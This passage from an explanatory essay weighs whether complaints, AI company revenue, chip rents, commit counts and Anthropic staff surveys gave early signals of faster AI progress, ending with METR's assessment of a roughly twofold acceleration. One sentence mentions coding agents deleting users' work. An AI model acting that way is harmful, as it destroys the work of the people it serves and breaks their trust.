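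Even a post whose sentiment is labelled correctly can be about something other than capability. The AI Downside's *'Gotten Lazy'* (2026), from a site devoted to AI's drawbacks, collected Reddit complaints from one week in August 2026. Some users said that Perplexity's answers had become shorter and lazier. Others objected to DeepSeek's prices, tighter usage limits in Codex, or Google's neglect of a Gemini model they preferred. A sentiment program would count all of these as negative, though only the Perplexity complaints are about the quality of the answers. To track capability, researchers would need to sort posts by subject before measuring their tone.

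### Who is posting?

People who post about a model are a small and unusual group of its users. They are more likely to write when an agent deletes their work than when it fixes a routine bug. Unlike respondents to formal surveys, they aren't asked about their background, so researchers rarely know whether a complaint comes from an experienced programmer or a beginner.

The number of complaints also grows with the number of users. Suppose a product has a million users and one in 1,000 complains each month. If the number of users triples and nothing else changes, monthly complaints rise from 1,000 to 3,000. A fault that affected 10,000 people and led one in 50 of them to post would add only 200 complaints. Researchers can partly correct for this by dividing complaints by active users, where companies publish that number. They can also look for jumps in complaints over a few days, since user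 numbers rarely change that fast.

Complaints are harder to interpret when a rival product launches around the same time as a fault. Anthropic's faults in August 2025 coincided with the release of GPT-5. In *Anthropic status*, Willison (2025) considered GPT-5 the first serious competitor to Claude for writing code in more than a year. Some developers who announced they were leaving Claude had probably run into a fault, but others may have just preferred GPT-5.

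Some posts may not come from users. In April 2025, the moderators of a Reddit debating forum revealed that researchers connected with the University of Zurich had posted more than a thousand AI-written comments there over several months, apparently without members noticing. A company or an enthusiast could do the same to promote a coding agent. That September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, read a series of posts about switching from Claude Code to Codex and wrote that he had assumed they were all fake or from bots, even though he knew from OpenAI's figures that Codex was growing strongly.

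## What do adoption, spending and code volume show?

Todd treats revenue as a favourite "benchmark" because it is the hardest to game. An employer has to pay for a coding agent every month, whereas a developer can praise one on a forum for free. Developers' behaviour can also diverge from their opinions. Between 2024 and 2025, their opinion of AI fell in Stack Overflow's surveys while the share who used it rose. In the spring of 2026, Claude Code users complained about faults that turned out to be real, while Anthropic's revenue was growing extremely fast.

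Capability kept rising in both periods, so behaviour was the better guide to the trend. But people also change their behaviour because a product gets cheaper, their employer insists, or a new program makes an existing capability easier to use.

### Revenue of AI companies

According to Todd, the combined revenue of the leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in the first months of 2026. These figures leave out Google's Gemini, whose revenue is hard to separate from the rest of Google's. In July, Wiblin put the annual growth rate of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue at 700% over the previous six months and 1,600% over the previous three. Anthropic's run rate, which is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, reached $47 billion in May.

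Annual rates make short bursts of growth look larger. Wiblin says Anthropic's revenue grew at an annual rate of 8,400% over five and a half months. Revenue would grow 85-fold if that rate lasted a year, but in five and a half months it grows seven- to eightfold.

Total revenue growth can also speed up when no single company's growth does. Suppose one company earns $10 billion and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another earns $1 billion and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, because the faster company makes up a growing share of the total. Todd thinks something like this happened as Anthropic caught up with OpenAI. Anthropic's own growth also sped up, with revenue roughly tripling in the first three months of 2026, but some of that came from taking market share.

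Revenue from an AI model depends on the number of customers, the number of tasks per customer, the number of tokens per task and the price per token. If the number of customers doubles, each customer assigns 1.5 times as many tasks, and each task uses 2.5 times as many tokens, revenue rises 7.5-fold at constant prices. Agents use many more tokens than chatbots because they read files, run code and retry after mistakes. A customer can therefore pay much more for a task without getting a proportionally better result.

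New products can raise revenue too. Wiblin credits Claude Cowork with bringing agents to millions more people, many of whom may have been paying for capabilities that programmers could already use. Some employers also treat AI use as a sign of productivity, which raises spending whether or not the work improves. A chip shortage holds revenue down by limiting how much computing power companies can sell.

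Wiblin reports that Anthropic's gross margin on running its models rose from 38% to over 70% in the year to May 2026, so selling below cost doesn't explain the company's growth. Customers kept buying more while paying well over what it cost to serve them. That is good evidence that they found the models useful, but it doesn't show how much of the usefulness was new.

### The rent for an old chip

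Wiblin reports that the rent for Nvidia's H100 chip rose by 50% between December 2025 and early July 2026, to slightly more than it had been two years before, even though the chip dates from 2022 and newer chips are much better. Over the past ten years, the cost of a given amount of computing power has fallen by around 30% a year. At that rate, the rent would have fallen by about 19% in those seven months, so it ended up about 85% above its expected level.

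Better models can raise the rent on a chip because they make it more productive. Todd estimates that one H100, which rented for around $2 an hour in the spring, can run about ten AI workers at the level of GPT-5. If better software lets each of them do work worth ten cents more an hour, someone renting the chip can pay another dollar an hour. In another of Todd's examples, an agent does a one-hour coding job for $0.30 that a person would do for $30. With a gap that wide, users could bid rents up a long way before agents stopped being worth the money.

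Revenue grows when a company launches new products. A chip's rent avoids this problem because the chip doesn't change. But rent depends on supply as well as demand. According to Wiblin, the world's computing power is tripling every year, while the number of machines that print advanced chips grows by about 20% a year. A shortage of memory or electricity could raise rents even if models stopped improving.

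AI companies also rent chips to train future models. A company that expects those models to be valuable will pay more for chips now, with investors' money if necessary. Rents could then rise before capability does, as a leading indicator should, but they would rise just as much if the company's expectations were wrong.

### Agents on GitHub and AI in ordinary businesses

Most of the world's software projects are on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. Anthropic reports that the share of projects there with coding-agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025. The share of commits that agents make could be far smaller than the share of projects they are active in. Suppose ten projects have 100 commits each, and agents make five of the commits in each of four projects. Agents are then active in 40% of the projects but make only 2% of the commits.

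The total number of commits has grown even faster. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts it at roughly a billion in all of 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026, about 14 times the 2025 weekly average. If people were still making as many commits as in 2025 and agents had caused all the growth, agents would be making about 93% of commits. This is only a rough guess, because GitHub has also gained users and some of the 2025 commits already came from agents.

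Counting the commits that agents sign would be more direct, but it would miss agent-written code that developers commit under their own names. Commits also vary in size, so an agent that commits after every small step makes more of them than a person who commits once a day, even if both write the same program.

Official statistics cover the whole economy and change much more slowly. The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they use AI to produce goods or services. The share answering yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to 9.7% in August 2025. Over the same period, the best time horizon grew about 25-fold. A business counts as a user whether one employee asks a chatbot for slogans or AI agents run its warehouse, so the figure doesn't measure how capable the AI is. These data also end before opinion about coding agents changed that winter.

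Businesses may respond slowly because buying an AI product is only the first step. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude, where the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around AI. If that takes a company a year, its adoption in 2026 partly reflects what models could do in 2025. The sample probably leaves out companies that tried AI and gave up, because all 58 were Anthropic customers.

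### Which series moved first?

The table compares the timing of each series with the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late November 2025.

| Series | When it changed | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| AI company revenue | Grew faster in 2025 than in 2024, then surged in early 2026 | Lagged Opus 4.5 by weeks or months |
| H100 rent | Began rising in December 2025 | Roughly coincided with Opus 4.5's release, or lagged it slightly |
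| GitHub projects with agent activity | More than doubled after late 2025 | Coincided or lagged, but the dates are too coarse to tell |
| US business adoption | Rose gradually from 2023 to 2025 | Lagged |

None of these series predicted Opus 4.5, and they didn't simply track the most capable models of the following spring either. Claude Mythos Preview wasn't on general sale, so most customers were paying for weaker models, and revenue had begun to surge months before Mythos appeared.

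Revenue and rents helped settle whether the winter's enthusiasm was a fad. Companies kept paying, which was separate evidence that agents had become useful at work, and that evidence came months before the next large developer survey. But by the time forecasters could see it, Opus 4.5 was no longer the best model.

Revenue also has an advantage over sentiment, because strong sales in one year can lead to better models in the next. Wiblin points out that revenue helps companies pay for research and training, and attracts investors who pay for more chips. A forecaster who uses revenue this way is predicting that money will buy progress, which is different from claiming that customers can see progress coming.

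### Eight times as much code

Anthropic's engineers adopted its models before the public could. The company reports that the number of lines of code merged per engineer per day was flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to rise in 2025, when Claude could run code instead of only suggesting it. In the second quarter of 2026, it was eight times its earlier level. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of merged code, up from a few percent before Claude Code appeared in February 2025.

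Anthropic gives the baseline as 2024 in one place and 2021 to 2025 in another. Output was flat from 2021 to 2024, so it hardly matters whether the baseline is 2024 alone or all four years. Including 2025 would raise the baseline, and an eightfold increase would then be a larger gain. Anthropic says that eightfold almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, gives figures for the quarters in between. Output per person was 2.5 times the baseline in the last quarter of 2025, when staff probably had access to Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. It was 5.8 times the baseline in the first quarter of 2026, when they were using Mythos Preview. Most of the rise came before outsiders could try Mythos Preview, so anyone who had these figures in March would have had an early sign of the model. But Anthropic didn't publish them until the second quarter, when growth had slowed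 from a factor of 2.3 per quarter to 1.4.

Kwa starts with the Cobb-Douglas model to convert the volume of code into a gain in a researcher's total output:

Y = Cᵝ × N¹⁻ᵝ

Y is the value of her output, C is the amount of code she writes, N is the amount of other work she does, and β is the share of her time she spent coding before AI. Kwa sets β at 0.5. If she writes eight times as much code and does the same amount of other work, Y rises by a factor of 8⁰·⁵, or 2.83.

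This formula assumes a particular relationship between code and other work, so Kwa tries a more general formula in which σ measures how easily code can replace other work. At σ = 0, more of one is useless without more of the other, while at high values the two are nearly interchangeable. For each σ, Kwa calculates how much faster coding must have become to produce eight times the code, assuming that researchers divide their time as productively as they can.

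| σ | How many times faster coding must be | Share of time spent coding with AI | Gain in total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 times |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 times |

The final column barely changes because two effects almost cancel out. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers spend less time coding and more on everything else, so coding must have become extremely fast to produce so much code. If code is a good substitute, they spend nearly all their time coding, so a smaller speedup is enough to explain the eightfold rise.

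The near-perfect cancellation is partly luck. In Kwa's approximation, the effect of σ disappears when code output has risen by a factor of e², or about 7.4, which is close to eight. If output had risen twentyfold, moving σ from 0.5 to 2 would change the estimated gain from 3.4 to 6.0. The figures do rule out the extreme case in which research needs code and other work in fixed proportions, because people who used to spend half their time coding could then at most double their code, even if coding took no time at all.

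The share of time spent coding, β, matters much more. Eight times as much code gives a 1.7-fold gain when β is 0.25 and a 4.3-fold gain when it is 0.7. Kwa chose 0.5 because it was roughly the median of what people considered reasonable, but acknowledges being quite unsure about it.

### What would lower the estimate?

AI may speed up unimportant code more than important code. When Kwa assumes this, the gain falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 times.

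AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In METR's early-2025 trial, ten developers completed tasks both with and without AI, and added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use it. Dividing by Kwa's central estimate of 1.83 reduces Anthropic's eightfold rise to 4.4-fold, for which the simple formula gives a gain of 2.1 times. Kwa doubts that longer code explains much of the growth in 2026, since AI was already writing most of the code at the end of 2025. But engineers who can no longer read everything an agent writes may let the code become more bloated.

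Some of the new code may be barely useful. Kwa's colleagues at METR have used agents to write code that nobody would have written by hand, such as a web page showing how a project's tasks depend on one another, and code to redo a whole statistical analysis for a single check. If half of Anthropic's code were worthless, the formula would give a twofold gain. If the remaining half were also 1.83 times as long as it needed to be, the gain would be about 1.5 times. Either problem alone would leave researchers about twice as productive, but the two together would remove most of the gain.

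Researchers may also spend too much time coding because they enjoy it. Kwa's model treats how people spend their time as evidence of what is valuable, much as economists infer a benefit from developers' refusal to work without AI. Suppose AI makes a researcher five times as fast at coding, and she enjoys it so much that she raises its share of her time from 50% to 80%. She writes eight times as much code but does only 40% as much other work, so her output rises by a factor of √(8 × 0.4), or about 1.8. If she had kept coding for half her time, her output would have risen by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. Someone who saw only the eightfold rise in her code would calculate √8, or about 2.8.

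Kwa estimates a gain of about 2.5 times from coding agents alone, and says that others at METR disagree. The true figure could be higher, because the model assumes that AI helps only with code. If AI also made other work 1.3 times as fast, the model's estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. Still, the estimate depends on the quality of Anthropic's code, which line counts can't measure.

### Following the same engineers

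A company's average can rise because it hires better people, and Anthropic tripled in size in a year. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, reduced this problem by following the same employees as they adopted new tools. A summary on PyTorchKR, a Korean developers' forum, explains the method. The researchers compared 192 engineers who took up coding agents with 74 who didn't, and dated adoption to the first month in which someone used an agent at least five times. In symbols:

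yᵢₜ = aᵢ + mₜ + δAᵢₜ + eᵢₜ

Here yᵢₜ is the code engineer i produces in month t, aᵢ is that engineer's usual level, mₜ is whatever affects everyone that month, Aᵢₜ is 1 once the engineer has adopted agents and 0 before, δ is the effect of adoption, and eᵢₜ is the remainder. Suppose an engineer goes from 20 commits a month to 50 after adopting agents, while engineers without agents go from 20 to 30. The comparison attributes 20 of the 30 extra commits to adoption.

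The Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn reports that output rose quickly after adoption, by more than chance would explain. This is better evidence that agents cause people to produce more code than the eightfold figure is. But engineers chose when to start using agents. Someone who has just moved to a project with a lot of routine code has a reason to adopt an agent that month, and would have produced more code anyway. The method can also give a misleading average when people adopt at different times and the effect keeps growing, because it partly compares late adopters with early ones whose output is still rising.

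The study also doesn't measure progress in the models, because it compares having an agent with not having one. A large δ could come from a model that hadn't improved for a year. To detect progress, a forecaster would want to know whether people who adopted agents after Opus 4.5 gained more than people who adopted them before.

Wilmers and colleagues tested whether agents' code was worse by comparing it with code that the same person wrote by hand in the same month and the same part of the codebase. The agents' code was no more likely to be removed within 90 days or to be reverted. This is evidence against the idea that most of it was junk, but it isn't conclusive. Engineers may have given agents the easier parts, and useless code can survive for 90 days because nobody looks at it.

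The share of junior staff among Anthropic's new technical hires also fell, from 27% in early 2025 to 9% in 2026, and postings for junior jobs fell especially sharply after December 2025. About a third of machine learning managers said in April that AI had led them to hire fewer people. Managers who leave a job unfilled take a risk, because the agents may turn out to be worse than they think. The timing fits the arrival of Opus 4.5, so hiring moved with capability or slightly after it. However, a famous, fast-growing company can also attract more experienced people, and the junior share began falling before agents became so popular.

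Wilmers and colleagues suggest that Anthropic could be a leading indicator for the wider economy. It is plausible that other companies will come to use AI as Anthropic does, since they will get similar tools later. But that doesn't mean Anthropic's workforce data predict what the next model will be able to do.

### More code or more software?

The study warns that "more code does not necessarily mean better code or business impact" (quoted in Token Runner's *The Missing Junior*, 2026). Research at other companies supports this. At more than 700 software firms, coding agents significantly increased the amount of code that developers produced, but not the amount of software that the firms shipped, according to an Ars Technica report summarised in Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026).

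Both results can be true because writing code is only one step in making software. Suppose a new feature takes ten working days: four to write the code, three to review it, and three to decide what to build and test it. If an agent makes writing the code eight times as fast, the feature still takes six and a half days, so the team works only about 1.5 times as fast. If the extra code also doubles review time, the feature takes nine and a half days and almost all of the gain disappears. Anthropic says human code review has become a bottleneck there for this reason.

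Agents produce far more output than people can read. In *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, Hochstein (2026) cites Wilmers and colleagues' estimate that someone in engineering or research would need 424 hours to read a week of agents' output, although a week has only 168 hours. In interactive sessions, agents spend about 80% of the time waiting for a person to respond. By August 2026, agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked, but Hochstein notes that the study does not address whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

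Employees have responded by spending more time managing agents. The share of Claude sessions used for writing agents' instructions, setting agents to check one another and monitoring their progress rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% the following spring. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'*, also reports that the median employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier. Better models could make this work unnecessary, or add to it by producing more for people to check.

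Shipped software is a stricter test of usefulness than lines of code, but it can miss real gains in capability. An agent that writes excellent code won't speed up a firm whose reviewers are already overloaded. Once AI can review code too, delivery may speed up suddenly even if models have been improving steadily. Anthropic already has Claude check every proposed change, and estimates that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Firms that still rely on human reviewers might see none of that improvement in their delivery figures until they change how they work.

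## Did staff at AI companies see acceleration before outsiders measured it?

Anthropic's researchers were working with Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026, before the company announced it in April. If any practitioners can give early warning of faster AI progress, people with this kind of access should be able to. But many of them own shares in their employer, and *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that Anthropic's stock market debut could be the biggest ever.

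Acceleration here means that models have begun to improve faster than before, partly because AI helps to build them. It is harder to notice than a better model. A researcher who works twice as fast may see no acceleration if new ideas have also become twice as hard to find.

### What Anthropic's staff reported

In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers. On average, they thought Claude made them about 50% more productive, and they put the gain a year earlier at about 20%.

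Anthropic reported the next figures that November in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, an account of the new model's abilities and risks. Staff who used Claude heavily reported a median uplift of 2 times and a mean of over 3 times, according to a thread by Hjalmar Wijk of METR that wunan quoted. A mean so far above the median suggests a few people gave very high answers. Wijk suspected the numbers were inflated, because at face value they implied progress ahead of even the most aggressive forecasts.

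In February 2026, Anthropic surveyed only 16 people about Claude Opus 4.6. It used their answers in a risk report to support the argument that the model couldn't automate research.

In March, Anthropic polled 130 employees from across its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced around four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI model. The comparison covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude work like the 800 or more bug fixes Claude shipped in April. The engineer in charge thought those fixes would have taken a person four years. Anthropic considered the fourfold figure plausible but expected the true uplift to be "somewhat lower".

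By October, the reported gain had reached about 12 times. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that this figure came from informal Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji on how much the best internal model sped up their work.

| Date | Respondents | Model | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 132 engineers and researchers | Claude models then in use | About 1.5 times, on average |
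| November 2025 | Heavy users of Claude | Opus 4.5 | Median of 2 times, mean over 3 |
| February 2026 | 16 staff | Opus 4.6 | Used as evidence that the model couldn't automate research |
| March 2026 | 130 staff from research teams | Mythos Preview | Median of 4 times |
| October 2026 | Staff who voted in Slack polls | Best internal model | About 12 times, on average |

The figures rise quickly, but they don't form a consistent series. If AI doubled the output of half a company's staff and did nothing for the rest, a survey of everyone would give an average of 1.5 times, while a survey of heavy users would give 2 times. The whole rise between August and November 2025 could therefore have come from asking different people. The later increases are too large to explain so easily, though the emoji polls were open to anyone who chose to vote.

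### The case against a fourfold gain

Anthropic first published the fourfold figure in the Mythos Preview system card, with almost no detail about the survey. Ryan Greenblatt responded in a Redwood Research article, *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. Taken literally, the figure means Anthropic would be equally happy with its AI tools or with a technical staff who had no AI but did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. Greenblatt called this speedup "serial labor acceleration" and thought it was very unlikely to be as high as 4. The article's best guess was about 1.55, and Greenblatt believed that well-informed Anthropic employees would also give a figure closer to 1.5 than to 4.

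Greenblatt was cautious because much else would have to be true if the fourfold acceleration were real. Overall AI progress would be about 1.75 times as fast. That is close to the doubling that Anthropic's safety policy treats as dramatic, yet Anthropic stated in the same system card that AI's effect was well short of a doubling. If the acceleration were real, Greenblatt would also have moved the median date for an Automated Coder from four years away to about 1.3 years away.

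An honest employee could still have answered "four times". If she spends half of a 40-hour week coding and AI makes her coding four times as fast, the same work takes 25 hours. She is then 1.6 times as fast overall, which is close to Greenblatt's guess, but someone thinking mainly about code would report the larger number. Greenblatt also distinguishes working faster from having more colleagues. A team four times the size achieves less than the original team would at four times the speed, because more people have to divide up the work and keep one another informed.

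In its May 2026 review of the risk report, METR concluded that the survey of 16 people provided little evidence about the level of risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor. METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. If one employee in ten had seen the model do something remarkable, a random sample of 16 would include none of them about 19% of the time.

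METR agreed with Anthropic that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk from automated R&D, but only because of other evidence, including METR's own tests. METR noted in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic's case relied substantially on evidence that wasn't public. It recommended larger surveys with finer answer options, and other evidence that might give earlier warning.

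In February, Anthropic used a staff survey to argue that AI wasn't yet automating research. A few months later, it used another to support the claim that AI was speeding research up. The two claims are compatible, since AI can make researchers much faster without replacing them. But neither survey was good enough to be strong evidence.

### From faster staff to faster research

Making researchers four times as fast doesn't make research four times as fast, because they still have to wait for experiments to run. Greenblatt models this with a Cobb-Douglas formula:

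P = L⁰·⁵⁵ × K⁰·⁴⁵

P is the pace of research, L is how many times faster the staff work, and K is how many times more computing power they have for experiments. If computing power stays the same, K is 1, and staff working four times faster would multiply the pace of research by 4⁰·⁵⁵, or about 2.1. Staff working 1.5 times faster would multiply it by about 1.25.

The pace of research still isn't the pace of AI progress, because models also improve when companies train them with more computing power. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of progress to research and one third to larger training runs. If only the research speeds up, overall progress becomes

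G = ⅔P + ⅓

times as fast. A fourfold speedup of staff then gives about 1.76.

The exponent is a guess. Greenblatt considers values from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, and the table shows how much they matter.

| Speedup of staff | Research pace, exponent 0.3 | Research pace, exponent 0.55 | Research pace, exponent 0.7 | Overall progress, exponent 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 1.13 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.17 |
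| 2 times | 1.23 | 1.46 | 1.62 | 1.31 |
| 4 times | 1.52 | 2.14 | 2.64 | 1.76 |
| 12 times | 2.11 | 3.92 | 5.69 | 2.95 |

Anthropic seems to have used a very different model from Greenblatt's. It estimated in the system card that doubling the pace of overall progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed. If that means a 40-fold uplift, progress would be more than five times as fast under Greenblatt's formula. For progress only to double, the exponent would have to be about 0.25, which is below Greenblatt's plausible range. Either Anthropic thought that computing power limited its research much more than Greenblatt did, or it didn't take the fourfold figure literally.

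Kwa estimated researchers' gains from Anthropic's code output instead of its surveys, so the estimate doesn't depend on what staff believed about their own speed. Kwa then applied the same uncertain exponent and got a research pace 1.77 times as fast.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic let METR examine whether the company's progress had accelerated. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the assessment, which ran from August 12 to October 29, 2026, with a team equal to about two and a half full-time staff. The team held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. The scores included those of unreleased models, though METR didn't try these models itself.

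The main measurement used AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also tried other reasonable ways of analysing the data, including different assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, and got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fitted about equally well. After considering evidence beyond AECI, most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

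When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low. In a hypothetical example, if a company's index had been rising by 10 points a year and its rivals' by 14, a speedup to 19 points a year would be 1.9 times the company's own earlier rate but only about 1.4 times its rivals' earlier rate. METR also suggests that Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do.

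dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found another pattern that matches it well. There is a large jump with Mythos, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. On this reading, part of the 1.9 comes from one unusually good model instead of a lasting increase in speed. It would still leave a considerable acceleration.

METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration under way in October 2026. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's researchers disagreed about the cause. According to Brinsa, one told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

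Readers can't check the 80% figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR disclosed which kinds of evidence were missing, such as estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR took no payment, but it depends on companies for access and said that criticising redactions might reduce its future access. One member of its team received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

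### Does a fourfold gain explain the acceleration?

At first sight, the March poll and METR's assessment agree closely. A fourfold gain for staff implies overall progress about 1.76 times as fast. The AI Futures Project calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) that METR's estimates imply a speedup of 1.7 times due to AI.

The match may well be accidental. Staff compared their output with what they would have produced without any AI, while METR compared Anthropic's progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, when staff already used AI. If AI had made them 1.3 times as productive then, by March 2026 they were only about 3.1 times as productive as during that period (4 ÷ 1.3). Greenblatt's formula would then predict overall progress 1.57 times as fast instead of 1.76.

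The dates don't match either. The poll was taken in March 2026, whereas METR's 1.9 is an average over the year to October. By the end of that year, staff were reporting a 12-fold gain, which would imply progress almost three times as fast. That is at the top of METR's range and above its central estimate, and the gap from the central estimate grows once the share not caused by AI is removed.

The choice of exponent is the main reason the match between METR's result and the survey answers could be a coincidence. With an exponent of 0.55, a 1.7-fold speedup in overall progress requires staff to work 3.7 times as fast. With 0.7, it requires 2.8 times, and with 0.3, about 11 times. METR's result is therefore consistent with almost any survey answer from 3 to 11.

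Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows how easily someone can reach a different match between estimated and reported speedups. If research accounts for between half and two thirds of progress, it must go 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty. With an exponent of 0.5, the required staff speedup is the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. Cotra settles on perhaps 10 times and notes that this is surprisingly close to the 12 times in the Slack polls.

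Both calculations are reasonable, so METR's result can't confirm either survey. It is consistent with a fourfold gain under one set of assumptions and about a tenfold gain under another. Cotra stresses that substantially higher or lower values are also plausible.

METR's assessment might help to estimate the exponent. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a twofold speedup from labour alone rules out the view that a fixed supply of computing power almost completely prevents faster research. Davidson still thinks it plausible that computing power will become a bottleneck later. But a forecaster who calculates the exponent by assuming that the staff surveys are right can't then use it to show that they are.

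### What sceptical outsiders expected

Outsiders who knew the field well had mostly expected a smaller effect. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. Greenblatt's spring estimate that staff were 1.55 times as fast gives 1.18 in the formula for overall progress, which is within the range Greenblatt had expected.

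When METR published its assessment, several forecasters changed their minds. Davidson wrote that AI was speeding up research much more than expected. Lifland and colleagues called the AI acceleration "very unexpected" and calculated that it was five months ahead of *AI 2027*, their scenario of very fast progress. Kokotajlo, who had expected the fastest progress among them, had given a 50% chance that AI would surpass the best human researchers before 2029. All of them now think this will probably happen in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

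Anthropic's staff were therefore right that AI was having a larger effect than most outsiders believed. Their reports would have supported that conclusion even after a large correction for exaggeration. Developers in METR's early-2025 trial overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about one and a half. Applying the same correction to Anthropic's fourfold figure gives 2.7, which implies overall progress nearly 1.5 times as fast. The adjustment is crude because nobody knows whether Anthropic's researchers exaggerate as much as those developers did, but the result is still higher than Greenblatt's forecast.

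The sceptics weren't clearly wrong, however. If we use the 1.4-fold acceleration across all developers and attribute 80% of it to AI, AI's contribution is about 1.3-fold, which is the top of Greenblatt's range. Greenblatt's estimate for spring may also have been accurate at the time, with most of AI's effect coming later in the year.

People inside Anthropic haven't always made better predictions than outsiders. The company predicted that powerful AI would arrive by early 2027, and Greenblatt gave this about a 6% chance in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*. METR found in October 2026 that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers saw "signs of life". With so little time left, Anthropic's prediction still looks doubtful. Staff may be better at judging how much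 AI helps them now than at predicting when it will be able to work without them.

### Did staff lead capability or only its publication?

Anthropic published the fourfold figure in April, about seven months before METR published its assessment in November, so forecasters who took the figure seriously had a long head start on those who waited. But METR estimates that progress began speeding up around October 2025, about five months before the March poll. Staff had given their 50% estimate before then, but 50% implies overall progress only 1.17 times as fast, and METR thinks other factors were important at that stage.

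Staff reports could lead capability more directly, because researchers' work is an input to future models. If a new internal model makes researchers much faster in March, the benefit should appear in the models they finish later that year. dprkay expects this delay to be fairly long. Reported gains rose sharply in March, and AECI scores kept rising quickly afterwards. This fits the theory, but one case at one company could easily be coincidence.

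In the same system card, Anthropic also reported that Mythos Preview had scored well above the trend on its capability index. This was better evidence than the poll that Anthropic's models had improved unusually fast, so a forecaster in April didn't need staff opinion to learn it. The poll could add evidence about whether AI had helped researchers make the improvement, which a benchmark can't show. But it did little to explain Mythos's own gains, since Anthropic attributed the ones it could identify to human research done without significant help from the AI models available at the time.

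Anthropic argued that if AI had caused the acceleration, an earlier model would be responsible, not Mythos Preview. Greenblatt found this odd, because if weaker models had already sped up research, Mythos should speed it up even more.

Anthropic's internal measurements gave an earlier and more useful signal than its polls. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the overall acceleration might already have exceeded 2. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it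 plausible that the models of July 15 had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

In August, people inside Anthropic had a good estimate of the acceleration, based on benchmark scores and other records rather than a general sense of working faster. Outsiders didn't get that estimate until November, though Anthropic's later system cards gave them part of the picture. Mowshowitz reports an estimated speedup of at least 1.5 times from the September card for Opus 5.5, and about 1.7 times from a card for a Haiku model. Including the scores of unreleased models raised the Haiku card's estimate to METR's figure of 1.9. Mowshowitz acknowledges that without those scores, one could still argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the rate of progress hadn't otherwise changed.

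Outsiders looking only at the public ECI would have had trouble seeing the acceleration. The ECI rose by about 18 points a year between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, and by about 19 a year between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5.2. Comparing three models is a crude way to measure a trend, but it shows why METR's result could have surprised a well-informed outsider.

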